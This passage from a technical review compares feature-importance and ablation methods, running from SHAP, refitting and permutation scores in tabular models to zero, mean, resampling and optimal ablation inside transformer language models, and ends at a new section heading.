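Customers who need the product use it more, report more bugs and renew more often. Salespeople give the largest discounts to customers who seem least interested. Need for the product was not among the eight features, so the model used bug reports and discounts as signs of it. Advertising spend was misleading for another reason. The company spent more on customers who used the product heavily or had recently upgraded, both of which did affect renewal. Because the learning algorithm favoured simple models, the model relied on advertising spend, which summarised both in a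 single number.

The SHAP values described the model correctly in each case, and a company could use the model to forecast revenue. Omission would not have corrected all of the errors. It might have given advertising a low score, because the other features contain nearly the same information. But bug reports contain information about a customer's need that no other feature does, so omitting them should make the forecast worse, even though reporting a bug has no effect on renewal.

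To estimate the effect of advertising, Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which has three steps:

1. Predict advertising spend from the other features, and record the errors.
2. Predict renewal from the same features, and record the errors.
3. Test whether the errors from step 1 predict the errors from step 2.

They correctly found no evidence of an effect (P = 0.85). Like omission, double machine learning uses only the part of a feature that the other features can't predict. But it measures how much the target changes per unit of that part, while omission measures how much the part improves the forecast. That improvement shrinks as the feature overlaps more with the others. Double machine learning therefore avoids the understatement that Janzing and colleagues criticise, but its estimate is less precise when the overlap is large.

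For discounts, the same method estimated a large negative effect. It can adjust only for causes that someone has measured, and nobody had measured need. Dillon and colleagues conclude that such cases require an experiment or some natural source of randomness. Giving customers random discounts differs from randomising a trained model's inputs because it breaks the link between discounts and need. Feeding random discounts to the model does not change what it learned from the old link. Raskutti and colleagues prove that when a feature's real values were assigned at random, it is independent of the target exactly when it has no effect. Without random assignment, statistical and causal irrelevance can differ.

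Adjusting for more features isn't always better. In the simulation by Dillon and colleagues, sales calls increased renewals partly by increasing a customer's other interactions with the company. When a model was trained on both features, its SHAP values attributed most of the effect to interactions and understated the effect of calls. The SHAP values of a model trained on sales calls alone were closer to the true effect. Choosing the right features required knowing that calls cause interactions and not the reverse.

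### Features that explain each other away

A feature can also get a misleading score because the target causes other features. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, describe a patient who eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes. The glucose reading is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast, in grams, Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for others, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. In this example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and breakfast has nothing to do with who they are.

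Suppose the reading is 125. After 20 grams of carbohydrate, we would expect about 93 from a healthy patient and 133 from a diabetic one, so the probability of diabetes is 96%. After 100 grams, we would expect 125 from a healthy patient, and the probability of diabetes is close to zero because the large breakfast already explains the high reading. Shapley values for C are therefore negative when C is high, and a careless reader could conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Statisticians call this collider bias, in which two independent causes become dependent once we know their common effect.

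Martin and Haufe propose observing the feature under study but setting the others by intervention. For a feature X and a set S of other features, the contribution is

E[Y | X, do(S)] − E[Y | do(S)],

and they average these contributions over sets in the usual way. If we set the glucose reading from outside, it no longer reveals anything about breakfast or diabetes, so C adds nothing and scores zero. All the credit goes to glucose. By their analysis, the causal Shapley values of Heskes and colleagues still give C a negative score, because those values explain the model, and an accurate model really does lower its estimate when C is high.

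Whether the negative score is an error again depends on the question. A doctor needs to know about the breakfast to diagnose correctly, and a model without it would do worse. C adds information and the model relies on it, so a score of zero would be the wrong answer to either question. The new scores also do not measure causal effects. Glucose scores highly, but in this example diabetes causes the high reading, so lowering the reading would not cure the diabetes. Martin and Haufe's method is best suited to finding features that are associated with the target, excluding associations that appear only because the analyst conditioned on a common effect.

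Martin and Haufe also applied their method to measurements of eight proteins, using the levels of seven to predict the eighth, PKA. One protein, PKC, had a slightly positive association with PKA on its own. Ordinary Shapley values gave it a mixed or negative relevance, while the new method kept it slightly positive. Nobody knows the correct score, so the evidence for the new result is that it agrees with the simple association, but Martin and Haufe argue that simple associations are not enough in general. Their simulated examples are more convincing because the causes are known. The method also requires a causal graph with no hidden common causes. It needs two fitted models for every feature and every set of other features, which rules it out for large problems in its present form.

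### Which scores help people who review cases?

An explanation can be a correct answer to its question and still be useless to its reader. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested this by comparing eight kinds of Shapley value. The 37 participants, five of them professional fraud analysts, decided whether cases were risky, then rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation. The cases came from five datasets, which covered maternal health, income, card fraud and two kinds of credit. Each participant saw a model's risk score and, except in the control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest Shapley values and a short text with reasons. The layout never changed, and participants didn't know which kind of value they were seeing.

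The table shows some results as odds ratios. A ratio of 1 means no difference from having no explanation or, for the clarity results, from the average explanation.

| Replacement for unknown features | Correct decision | Higher confidence | Clear explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal, joint draws | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Marginal, separate draws | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
| Conditional | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
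| Fixed baseline of zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |

None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but the data are compatible with moderate ones. For separate draws, the standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.7. The model itself mattered most, since participants made far more mistakes when the risk score was wrong. Confidence rose clearly with conditional replacement but hardly at all with joint marginal draws, so the finding that explanations make people overconfident applies much more to some kinds of explanation than to others.

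Oliveira e Silva and colleagues therefore advise caution with conditional values in this kind of work. However, to produce explanations quickly, they trained neural networks to approximate each kind of Shapley value, which weakens the comparison. The network for joint marginal draws identified the same top feature as a slower, more accurate calculation in 80% of cases, but the network for conditional values did so in only 63%. Some of what participants saw as conditional values was therefore approximation error, and better estimates might have affected them differently.

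## What does the critique change for methods that ablate input features?

Many explanation methods score a feature by removing it and measuring how the model's output or accuracy changes. *Explaining by Removing* classifies 26 of them by three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to combine the results for different sets of features. Janzing and colleagues' objection to omission concerns the first choice, so the table groups the main methods by how they remove a feature.

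| Method | Procedure | What the score estimates | Does the critique apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-covariate-out | Train a new model without the feature and compare test losses | What the feature adds to the others | Yes, if someone reads the score as an influence |
| Remove-and-retrain benchmark | Overwrite the inputs that an explanation ranks highest, train a new model and measure the loss of accuracy | What those inputs add to the rest | Yes, if someone uses it to check what the original model relied on |
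| Permutation importance | Keep the model and shuffle the feature's column in the test data | How much the model relies on the feature | No |
| Randomised ablation | Keep the model and draw the feature from its overall distribution | How much the model relies on the feature | No |
| Occlusion and zero-masking | Keep the model and overwrite the feature with a fixed value, such as a grey patch or zero | The effect of switching to that value | Not directly, but the score depends on the value |

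### Methods that train a new model

Leave-one-covariate-out suits decisions about which data to collect, and *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* recommends the quantity it targets for that purpose. If a hospital wants to know whether a blood test is worth paying for, and another test already gives the same information, a score of zero is correct. The critique matters to someone who wants to explain an existing model, because leave-one-covariate-out replaces that model with a refitted one. mlr-org's *Getting Started with xplainfi*, a tutorial for software that offers both kinds of score, notes that the refitting methods give a warning if the user supplies a trained model.

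The score also depends on how the analyst retrains. To save computation, *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* chooses each algorithm's settings once, using all the features, and reuses them for the smaller models. It acknowledges that these settings may not suit every smaller model, so part of a drop in accuracy may come from them.

Remove-and-retrain benchmarks test other explanation methods, usually on images. Researchers retrain the model because it may do badly on overwritten images only for lack of having seen any. But a retrained model can learn to use inputs that the original ignored. Suppose the data contain two matching thermometers and an unrelated rain gauge, and the forecast repeats the first thermometer. A correct explanation gives all the credit to the first thermometer, while another wrongly splits it between the two. If we overwrite the two inputs ranked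 highest by the wrong explanation and retrain, we lose both thermometers and the new forecast fails. Under the correct explanation, the second thermometer and the rain gauge tie for second place, so if we break ties at random, we overwrite both thermometers only half the time. The benchmark therefore favours the explanation that is wrong about the model, although that explanation better identifies which inputs contain the information.

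### Shuffling before training and after it

Merrick's *Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* scores a feature by replacing its values with random draws from its marginal distribution, as Breiman's shuffling does, and adds two kinds of confidence interval. One treats the dataset as a sample and shows how far the score might be from its value over the whole population. The other treats the dataset as fixed and covers only the randomness of the draws, so it can't show how the score would change with new data.

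Both techniques randomise the feature after training, whereas shuffling the column before training is a form of refitting. Method names don't always make this clear. For example, *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) uses "leave-one-covariate-out" for a procedure that shuffles the feature in the training data and then fits a new model.

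*Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) finds that shuffling one variable and removing it have nearly the same effect on a forest's accuracy. The paper's explanation is that trees will hardly ever split on a variable that has become noise, which makes sense only if the variable is shuffled before training. The finding therefore compares two forms of refitting, and isn't evidence that permutation importance, which shuffles after training, agrees with leave-one-covariate-out. Even these two methods of refitting give different results once several variables are shuffled, because at some splits a tree has only noise variables to choose from and has to use one of them.

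### CXPlain and its appeal to Granger

Schwab and Karlen (2019), in *CXPlain*, train one model to explain another. Their method has four steps:

1. Record the original model's loss on each training case.
2. Overwrite one feature with zero, or with its average over the dataset, and record the loss again. The increase is the feature's raw score. Repeat this for every feature.
3. Divide the raw scores for each case by their sum, which turns them into shares.
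4. Train a second model to predict these shares from the input.

With N cases and p features, the first two steps take N(p + 1) evaluations of the original model. For images, Schwab and Karlen treat blocks of neighbouring pixels as single features, because removing one pixel hardly changes the output. Once trained, the second model explains a new case quickly and doesn't require the true outcome as an input.

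Schwab and Karlen call the scores causal because they use Granger's definition, by which X causes Y if adding X to all the other information makes Y easier to predict. They say this definition assumes that the data include every relevant variable and that causes come before effects. In general, nobody can verify these assumptions from observations, but both hold for a trained model because its inputs come before its output and are the only things that affect it.

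The trouble is that Granger's definition compares two predictors, each the best possible for its own set of variables. CXPlain uses one predictor, built for all the features, and feeds it an artificial value. For the forecast that repeats the first of two matching thermometers, where readings are 10 or 20 degrees, these are the increases in average squared error:

| How to simulate the absence of the first thermometer | Increase |
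|---|---|
| Granger's comparison, with the best forecast from the second | 0 |
| Overwrite the reading with its average, 15 °C | 25 |
| Overwrite the reading with 0 °C | 250 |
| Overwrite the reading with 0 °F, if the instrument uses Fahrenheit | about 1,100 |

The first thermometer causes the forecast, since the forecast is a copy of its reading. By Granger's definition it would not, because the second thermometer predicts the forecast perfectly. Schwab and Karlen's two assumptions both hold here, but inferring no causal influence from a score of zero also requires faithfulness, which exact copies violate. CXPlain gets the right answer because it doesn't do what Granger proposed. It is better justified by what Janzing and colleagues argued in 2019, that setting an input to a value is an intervention on the model.

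CXPlain therefore avoids the error that Janzing and colleagues found in omission, but its scores depend on the value it fills in. Converting the scores to shares of the total doesn't solve this. Suppose a forecast averages the two thermometers, and the second records in Fahrenheit. If we overwrite each reading with zero on its own scale, the first thermometer gets 11% of the credit on a cold day and 22% on a warm one, although the forecast uses both equally. Schwab and Karlen advise using zero only where it has no special meaning, and in their image experiments all pixels share one scale. They also write that a scheme based on the feature's distribution could be "more principled", and cite the 2013 paper by Janzing and colleagues.

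The score also differs from the definition in that it measures error against the true outcome, while the definition is about predicting the model's output. If the true temperature is 17.5 degrees and masking a feature moves the forecast from 20 to 15, the error is 2.5 degrees before and after masking. The feature scores zero for that case, although masking it moved the output by 5 degrees.

Schwab and Karlen tested CXPlain on two image classifiers, one for telling the digit 8 from 3 and one for telling gorillas from zebras. For 100 images each, they masked the pixels that an explanation ranked highest (the top 10% for digits, 30% for animals) and measured how much the classifier's log odds changed. CXPlain did about as well as the best competitor on digits and better than all of them on animals. However, CXPlain is trained to predict how masking changes a model's loss, so a test that also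 masks pixels suits it. The results show that CXPlain learned to predict the effects of masking well, but not that masking is the right way to simulate a feature's absence.

Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, object that CXPlain's score "does not have an interventionist interpretation" unless the analyst has measured all relevant variables. This objection seems too strong for a model's own inputs, because nothing else affects the output directly.

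The objection does apply to features that are not inputs, which are the ones Sani and colleagues want to use. They think explanations should refer to things people understand, such as the shape of a bird's wing, rather than to pixels. In their simulation, 5,000 images contain bars, circles and rectangles. The target depends only on vertical bars and circles, but circles also make rectangles more likely. They trained a classifier on the pixels and then left circles off the list of features that could explain its output. A Granger-style comparison would attribute influence to rectangles, because they help predict whether the omitted circles are present. Sani and colleagues instead used an algorithm that searches for causal graphs and allows for hidden common causes. It correctly found that rectangles and the output were associated only through something not on the list.

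But their method has the same weakness as Granger's test. It assumes faithfulness and that no feature on the list determines another, so it doesn't work when two features are exact copies.

Schwab and Karlen themselves warn that their scores do not show whether an input causes the outcome in the real world.

### Pedestrians, cars and basketball players

Makansi and colleagues wanted to know whether models that predict people's paths use information about the people nearby. They treated each neighbour as a feature and calculated Shapley values for the model's accuracy. These models represent a scene as a network of links between people, so removing a neighbour only requires cutting a link. The model stays fixed, and its input is a scene without that person.

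They also removed all the neighbours at once. These are the average displacement errors for their own model, a version of Trajectron++. Each error is the average distance between the true path and the best of several predicted paths. The scales may differ between datasets, so only the two values in a row are comparable.

| Dataset | With neighbours | Without neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians (ETH-UCY) | 0.30 | 0.30 |
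| University campus (SDD) | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Driving (nuScenes) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Basketball (SportVU) | 4.78 | 7.49 |

On the first three datasets, the neighbours made no visible difference, and a random person added to the scene scored about as high as a real neighbour. On basketball data, removing the other players and the ball raised the error by 57% and more than doubled the error at the end of the path, from 5.22 to 11.18. The original Trajectron++ used them less, and removing them raised its average error from 4.86 to 6.62.

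Makansi and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they replaced the removed players with random ones from other games, and they preferred deletion because it needs less computation. That check covers only one model and one dataset, and it doesn't test refitting, because both versions keep the trained model fixed. Makansi and colleagues point out this difference from Granger's method, which would train separate models with and without the feature.

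A model refitted without the other players could learn to get more out of a player's own past movements, so with good training its error should be no higher than 7.49. It would also have less information, so its error should be no lower than 4.78. If a player's own path already reveals much of what the others are doing, as in the copying series, the error would be close to 4.78, and refitting would make the interaction look weak.

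This also limits what the first three rows show. Once a pedestrian has begun to swerve around someone, the pedestrian's past path already reflects that person's influence, so a model may predict the rest of the swerve without using data about anyone else. Makansi and colleagues accept that a score near zero doesn't rule out influence, because a model may not have learned to use it. Their results are good evidence that the models didn't use data about the neighbours, but weaker evidence that the neighbours had no influence.

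Removing people also produces less realistic scenes in some datasets than in others. A street with one fewer pedestrian is an ordinary scene, but every basketball scene in the data has ten players and a ball. Part of the rise from 4.78 to 7.49 may therefore come from showing the model a player alone on the court, which never happens in the training data. The check can't rule this out, because adding a player from another game also makes the scene unrealistic.

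### When the choice matters

If each feature is independent of all the others together, an optimal model's shuffling score under squared error is exactly twice its refitting score, because shuffling scores predictions made from single random draws of the feature rather than the average of those predictions. This factor is the same for every feature, so both methods rank the features in the same order.

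To see what dependence does, suppose that Y is a weighted sum of features plus noise, that the model has learned the correct weights, and that X has weight a. Let R² be the share of X's variance that a linear regression can predict from the other features. Then

- shuffling score: 2a² Var(X)
- refitting score: a² Var(X) (1 − R²)

so the second is (1 − R²)/2 times the first. If X has only one other feature to depend on, R² is the square of their correlation:

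| Correlation | Refitting score as a share of the shuffling score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.8 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 1% |

Correlation between features therefore has little effect on the ratio of the shuffling score to the refitting score unless the features are near-duplicates. In a linear model, this ratio is twice the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − R²), which statisticians already calculate as a routine check on regressions. An analyst can use it to estimate one score from the other without retraining the model.

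Low correlations between pairs of features don't guarantee that omitting a feature and randomising it will give similar results, because a feature can depend on several others jointly. Suppose X and Z are independent, fair coin tosses and a third feature records whether they differ. Every pair of these features is independent, but any two determine the third. Omitting X loses no information, while shuffling it can make the predictions of a model that uses it much worse.

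Refitting and shuffling can also disagree when the outcome depends on a product of features. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* gives an example in which Y is the product of two independent features, Z and W, plus noise, and a third feature, Q, has correlation ρ with Z. All three features have mean 0 and variance 1. The refitting scores are 1 − ρ² for Z, 1 for W and 0 for Q. If ρ is 0.9, Z scores 0.19, about a fifth of W's score. But Z and W play the same role in the product, and shuffling either one in the true formula raises the error by 2.

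Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, in *On Feature Removal for Explainability in Dynamic Environments*, show the effect of dependence between features in a simulated data stream. The four features were exact copies of each other for the first 10,000 cases and independent after that. The target always depended only on the first feature, but the model learned to use the second while the features were copies. During that period, marginal replacement gave the second feature a high score, while conditional replacement gave all four similar scores. After the change, the model had to switch to the first feature, and both methods gave that feature a high score. *TRIP* (2025) finds the same pattern in ordinary simulated datasets, with the two kinds of score similar for independent features and far apart for correlated ones. Neither result involves refitting, but for a good model, conditional replacement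 should give similar results to refitting.

### Refitting and shuffling on the same data

Recent work includes some direct comparisons. Bladen and colleagues derive formulas for linear models with p features that are all correlated with one another to the same degree. They build each feature from its own random source plus a share Δ of every other feature's source. They take the square root of each score, which puts it on the same scale as the feature's weight β:

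- shuffling: β √(2 Var(X))
- refitting: β (1 − Δ) √(1 + c)

Here c is the amount by which each remaining feature's weight grows, per unit of β, when the model has to do without X. With three features and a weight of 1, the formulas give 1.41 and 1.00 when the features are independent. When Δ is 0.5, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.83, they give 1.73 and 0.60, and when Δ is 0.99, they give 2.43 and 0.01. (The shuffling score rises only because the features' variance grows with Δ in this design.)

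Bladen and colleagues present their expression for c as a conjecture, supported by simulations. But c is the coefficient that each of the other features gets when X is regressed on all of them, so the formula for refitting follows from standard algebra. In their simulations, with up to 12 features and 2,000 cases, linear models matched both formulas closely. Random forests followed the same trends less exactly, and their shuffling scores were well below the formula's predictions when the features were independent.

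*xplainfi* runs both methods with random forests on 5,000 simulated cases. The target is 2x₁ + x₃ plus a little noise. It doesn't depend on x₂, which has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁.

| Feature | Weight in the target | Shuffling | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 2 | 6.67 | 0.753 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.152 | 0.002 |
| x₃ | 1 | 1.82 | 0.498 |
| x₄ | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.004 |

The two columns use different scales, because the refitting scores appear to be medians over cases and the shuffling scores are averages, but the ratios within each column are still informative. Feature x₁ scores 3.7 times as high as x₃ under shuffling but only 1.5 times as high under refitting. The formulas for a perfect linear model give ratios of 4 and 1.44, respectively. Both methods rank x₁ first, but an analyst who used refitting would greatly underestimate how much more the target depends on x₁ than on x₃.

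Shuffling also gives x₂ a small positive score, about 2% of the score for x₁, because the forest partly uses x₂ in place of x₁. When *xplainfi* repeats the shuffling with boosted trees, where each tree is built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, the share falls to less than 0.1%, though that run measures accuracy by R² instead of squared error. The score for a feature that merely resembles a useful one therefore depends on the learning algorithm.

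The mlr-org tutorial provides the opposite case, a standard test problem in which all ten features are independent and the last five are irrelevant. It uses a random forest and only 300 cases. These are the scores for the five relevant features:

| Feature | Shuffling | Refitting | Refitting as a share of shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.47 | 3.62 | 66% |
| 2 | 8.31 | 5.60 | 67% |
| 3 | 1.19 | 0.97 | 81% |
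| 4 | 12.24 | 7.77 | 63% |
| 5 | 2.01 | 0.92 | 45% |

The rankings are the same except that features 3 and 5 swap places, and their refitting scores are too close for the swap to be very meaningful. Individual shuffling scores for feature 2 ranged from 4.5 to 12.7, depending on the shuffle and on the part of the data used for testing. Most of the shares are above the expected 50%, probably because a forest trained on 200 cases at a time responds too weakly to its inputs. Feature 4 adds 10 times its value to the target, so a perfect model would give it a shuffling score of 16.7 and a refitting score of 8.3. Its actual refitting score is close to 8.3, but its shuffling score is too low, as one would expect if shuffling measures how strongly this particular forest responds.

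All of these comparisons use simulated data. On real data, the clearest disagreement is still over temperature in Hooker and Mentch's bicycle rental data.

Refitting can be inaccurate even for the quantity it is meant to estimate. In the tutorial, all five irrelevant features had negative refitting scores, between −0.07 and −0.23, meaning the forest did slightly better when any one of them was left out. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) tests refitting with boosted trees on 1,000 simulated cases with 50 correlated features, most of them irrelevant. On average over 30 runs, refitting failed to give the irrelevant features a score of zero, but a form of conditional replacement succeeded. It also needed much less computation, because it kept the original model and trained only a simple linear model to predict each feature from the others.

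## Does the critique apply to ablations inside neural networks?

Researchers also ablate parts of a neural network to find out which parts produce a given behaviour. Most of these researchers study transformers, the networks behind today's language models. A transformer represents each piece of its input text, called a token, as a list of numbers, and updates these lists layer by layer. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and an MLP, a block of neurons that processes each token separately. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to a running total, and the network calculates its prediction from the final total. The output of a neuron, head or layer for a given input is called its activation.

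### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

The rest of the network needs some value in place of the missing activation. There are three common choices:

- Zero ablation: set the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation: set it to its average over many inputs.
- Resampling ablation: run the network on another, randomly chosen input and use the activation from that run.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) treats an activation as an average plus a deviation that depends on the input. Zero ablation removes both, and mean ablation removes only the deviation. To see how much this can matter, suppose the output contains the activation times a weight w, and nothing else in the network uses the activation. If it has mean μ and variance σ², these are the average squared changes in the output, with two examples for w = 1:

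| Replacement | Formula | Mean 0, variance 1 | Mean 3, variance 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | w²(μ² + σ²) | 1 | 10 |
| Mean | w²σ² | 1 | 1 |
| Resampling | 2w²σ² | 2 | 2 |

All three methods keep the network's weights and set one of its values from outside, so they are interventions. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, write them as do(A = a). Resampling ablation is marginal replacement applied to an internal part. The 2013 objection by Janzing and colleagues doesn't apply directly to any of the three, because it concerns omission, where a new predictor can make up for the missing variable by using the others.

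This connection is an inference, because researchers who ablate neural networks seldom cite Janzing. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, cite the 2019 paper by Janzing and colleagues as an example of resampling input features and of using Shapley values. They don't cite the 2013 paper, and McGrath and colleagues discuss neither paper.

### Training a new predictor on the remaining activations

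The objection does apply if someone leaves out an activation and trains a new predictor on the others. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, since the network calculates all of them from the same input. Near-duplicates, which are an awkward special case among input features, are normal inside a network.

Suppose a network calculates h₁ = x and h₂ = 2x from its input x, and outputs h₁. A new predictor given only h₂ can halve it without losing accuracy, so omission gives h₁ a score of zero. Mean ablation gives h₁ a score equal to the variance of x, because the network cannot switch to h₂. Conditional replacement would also give zero, as it does for matching thermometers.

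The tuned lens, a popular tool, comes close to omission. It uses a trained linear map from the activations after some layer to the final ones, so it can produce a prediction without running the later layers. Li and Janson built an alternative that keeps the later MLPs and replaces only the outputs of the later attention layers, at the last token, with constants. In GPT-2 XL, the loss of their version fell below 0.01 at around layer 35, while the tuned lens never reached a loss that low. A refitted predictor can therefore also make the missing layers look too important if it is too simple to approximate what they compute.

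Li and Janson then disturbed the intermediate activations and checked whether each tool's prediction changed as the network's did. Their version matched the network better at every layer. They warn that a trained map may respond to signals that merely predict what later layers will add, which is the same problem that arises when a refitted forecast uses the second thermometer.

### Optimal ablation

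Li and Janson ask how well a network could have performed without a given part. This sounds like omission, but they allow only one thing to change, the constant that replaces the part's activation:

a* = argmin E[ℓ(f(X; A = a), f(X))]

Here f(X; A = a) is the network's output when the activation is set to a, and ℓ measures how far that output is from the original. For the forecast that repeats the first of two matching thermometers, the best constant is the average reading, so the score is 25, not zero. Optimal ablation therefore doesn't give a part a score of zero just because another part duplicates its information.

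They argue that other replacements mix two kinds of damage, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the current input, while spoofing inserts wrong information, such as an activation that belongs to a different sentence. They tested this on GPT-2 small, with prompts that introduce two people, such as Mary and John, and stop just as Mary hands something over. The model correctly continues with "John". They ablated each attention head and MLP in turn. For comparison, they used counterfactual ablation, which replaces the activation with one from the same prompt with different names.

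| Replacement | Optimal ablation's score as a share of this score (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

For a typical part, zero ablation gives a score nine times as high as the best constant does. Li and Janson attribute the whole excess to spoofing. This follows from their definitions, because no replacement that ignores the input can do better than the best constant. The excess is an error for someone who wants to know how much the part's information contributes to the network's performance, but not for an engineer who expects the part to output wrong values and needs to know how the network responds to them.

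For resampling, part of the excess comes from scoring single random draws, which doubles the score in the simple linear case. In the experiment, resampling scores also appear nearly twice as high as mean-ablation scores.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms in networks, has since adopted optimal ablation as one of its ways to replace activations. It first sets the replacement value to the mean activation, then adjusts that value by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps.

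### When the replacement value changes the result

Zero and mean ablation often give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for school maths problems. Performance on those problems fell by 40.6% under zero ablation and 36.3% under mean ablation, a gap smaller than the variation between samples of the data. Ablating five random heads reduced performance by about 6%.

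*Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) suggests when to expect zero and mean ablation to give similar results. For each grammatical phenomenon, it identified the top 1% of units from 500 pairs of sentences, ablated them, and measured accuracy on 500 other pairs. In five models, the drops in accuracy under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. Average activations in the first five models are close to zero, so the two replacements are almost the same, whereas GPT-2's averages often differ from zero. The difference between the two replacements corresponds to the μ² term in the table of formulas.

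That term can dominate. Some vision networks have register tokens, which are extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that setting these tokens to zero harms performance, but that replacing them with more plausible values, in any of three ways, does not. The networks need typical values in those positions, but on standard tests it doesn't matter which image the values come from. Someone who tried only zeros would have concluded that the registers hold important information about each image.

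Ablating with zeros can also make a small set of parts, called a circuit, look better at producing a behaviour than it is. To test whether a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, researchers keep it and ablate everything else. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports that the same circuits preserved the model's prediction in 33% of cases with zeros but only 3% with resampling. Most of what a model's parts add to the running total lowers the score of the token the model finally predicts. Zeroing the parts outside the circuit removes this effect, so the token's score can end up higher than in the intact model. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) gives a similar warning about interfering heads.

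*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation experiment, including the replacement value, the size of the parts ablated and whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it. No two of the published studies it examines make the same six choices, so their scores are hard to compare.

### Later parts that compensate

Even with a well-chosen replacement, ablation can give a low score to a part that the network uses, because later parts compensate for the loss. McGrath and colleagues measured this in a 7-billion-parameter, 32-layer version of the language model Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport a person plays, and replaced each layer's output with outputs from 15 other prompts.

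They distinguish two effects of an ablation on the score of the token that the model predicts:

- The direct effect is the change when every other part keeps its original activation.
- The total effect is the change when later parts recalculate their activations from the altered input.

In most layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be larger because damage to one layer should disturb those after it. Compensation was strongest at the middle layers, where later parts of the network restored about 70% of the loss. Removing a middle layer that directly added one point to the token's score would therefore lower the score by only about 0.3 points.

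Compensation came from two sources. In some examples, when McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. Late MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading token also lowered it less. Earlier researchers had suspected that compensation was caused by dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but this model was trained without it.

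Compensation differs from redundancy. Randomising one of five copies of a bit leaves the other four unchanged, whereas an ablation in Chinchilla changes the activations of later layers. Neither case involves refitting, because the weights stay fixed. The low score comes from the network's own mechanism, as with the genes in Ay and Krakauer's work.

The direct effect resembles what Janzing and colleagues measured in 2013, which was the effect of cutting a single arrow. Here the corresponding arrow runs from a layer to the output. Ablating the layer cuts all its outgoing arrows, so compensation can hide the layer's total effect without weakening its direct arrow. McGrath and colleagues do not draw this comparison, and they measure changes in a token's score rather than relative entropy.

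### Do later parts respond to damage?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that later parts of a network respond to an ablation just as they always do, although the word "compensate" suggests that they start to do something new. The researchers asked four language models whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that accounted for over half of the verdict. They then moved these core neurons in steps between their values for a true statement and for a matching false one. On this scale, λ = 1 is the neuron's normal value, λ = 0 is the midpoint and λ = −1 is its value for the opposite statement.

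If a later unit switched on only when the core neuron's signal was lost, its contribution would stay flat and then jump. Instead, it followed a straight line:

contribution = baseline + γλ

Of the 81 later units that the core neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of them, γ was negative, so they counteracted the core neuron's signal even in the intact model, and did so less as the signal weakened. Lines fitted to three values of λ also predicted the contributions at two others, with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

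The same scale shows why conventional ablations are hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron's value is 5 for a true statement and 3 for the matching false one. Setting it to 4, the midpoint, removes the distinction. Setting it to 0 puts it 4 below the midpoint, when the false statement puts it only 1 below. Zero ablation would then strongly favour the verdict "false", even when "false" is correct and the ablation was meant to remove the neuron's support for it.

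The evidence covers one task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose the units because their outputs favour or suppress words related to truth. The straight line also holds only for λ between −1 and 1, while zero ablation can correspond to a value well outside that range.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) finds a different balance between the sources of repair. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, other parts restored 0.97 points of the answer's lead. Of this, 0.51 came from parts that contributed more to the answer, and the rest came from weaker suppression and the final rescaling of the running total. With twenty or more heads ablated, the effect of increased contributions was at least twice that of weaker suppression. The two findings may be compatible, because a unit with a fixed negative slope could already support the answer and support it more once the signal weakens.

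In at least one vision model, compensation depends on the content of the ablated block, not just on the size of the disturbance. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) shows this by comparing ablations with artificial changes of the same size that are unrelated to what the block had computed.

Ablating one part at a time is a poor way to find backup parts. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by their importance after other heads are ablated. On the task with Mary and John, this ranking separated known backup heads from others with an AUC of 0.941 to 0.974, depending on the replacement value (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Single ablations reached only 0.603 to 0.753. Which heads were ablated together mattered more here than which replacement value was used.

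### Internal states that never occur naturally

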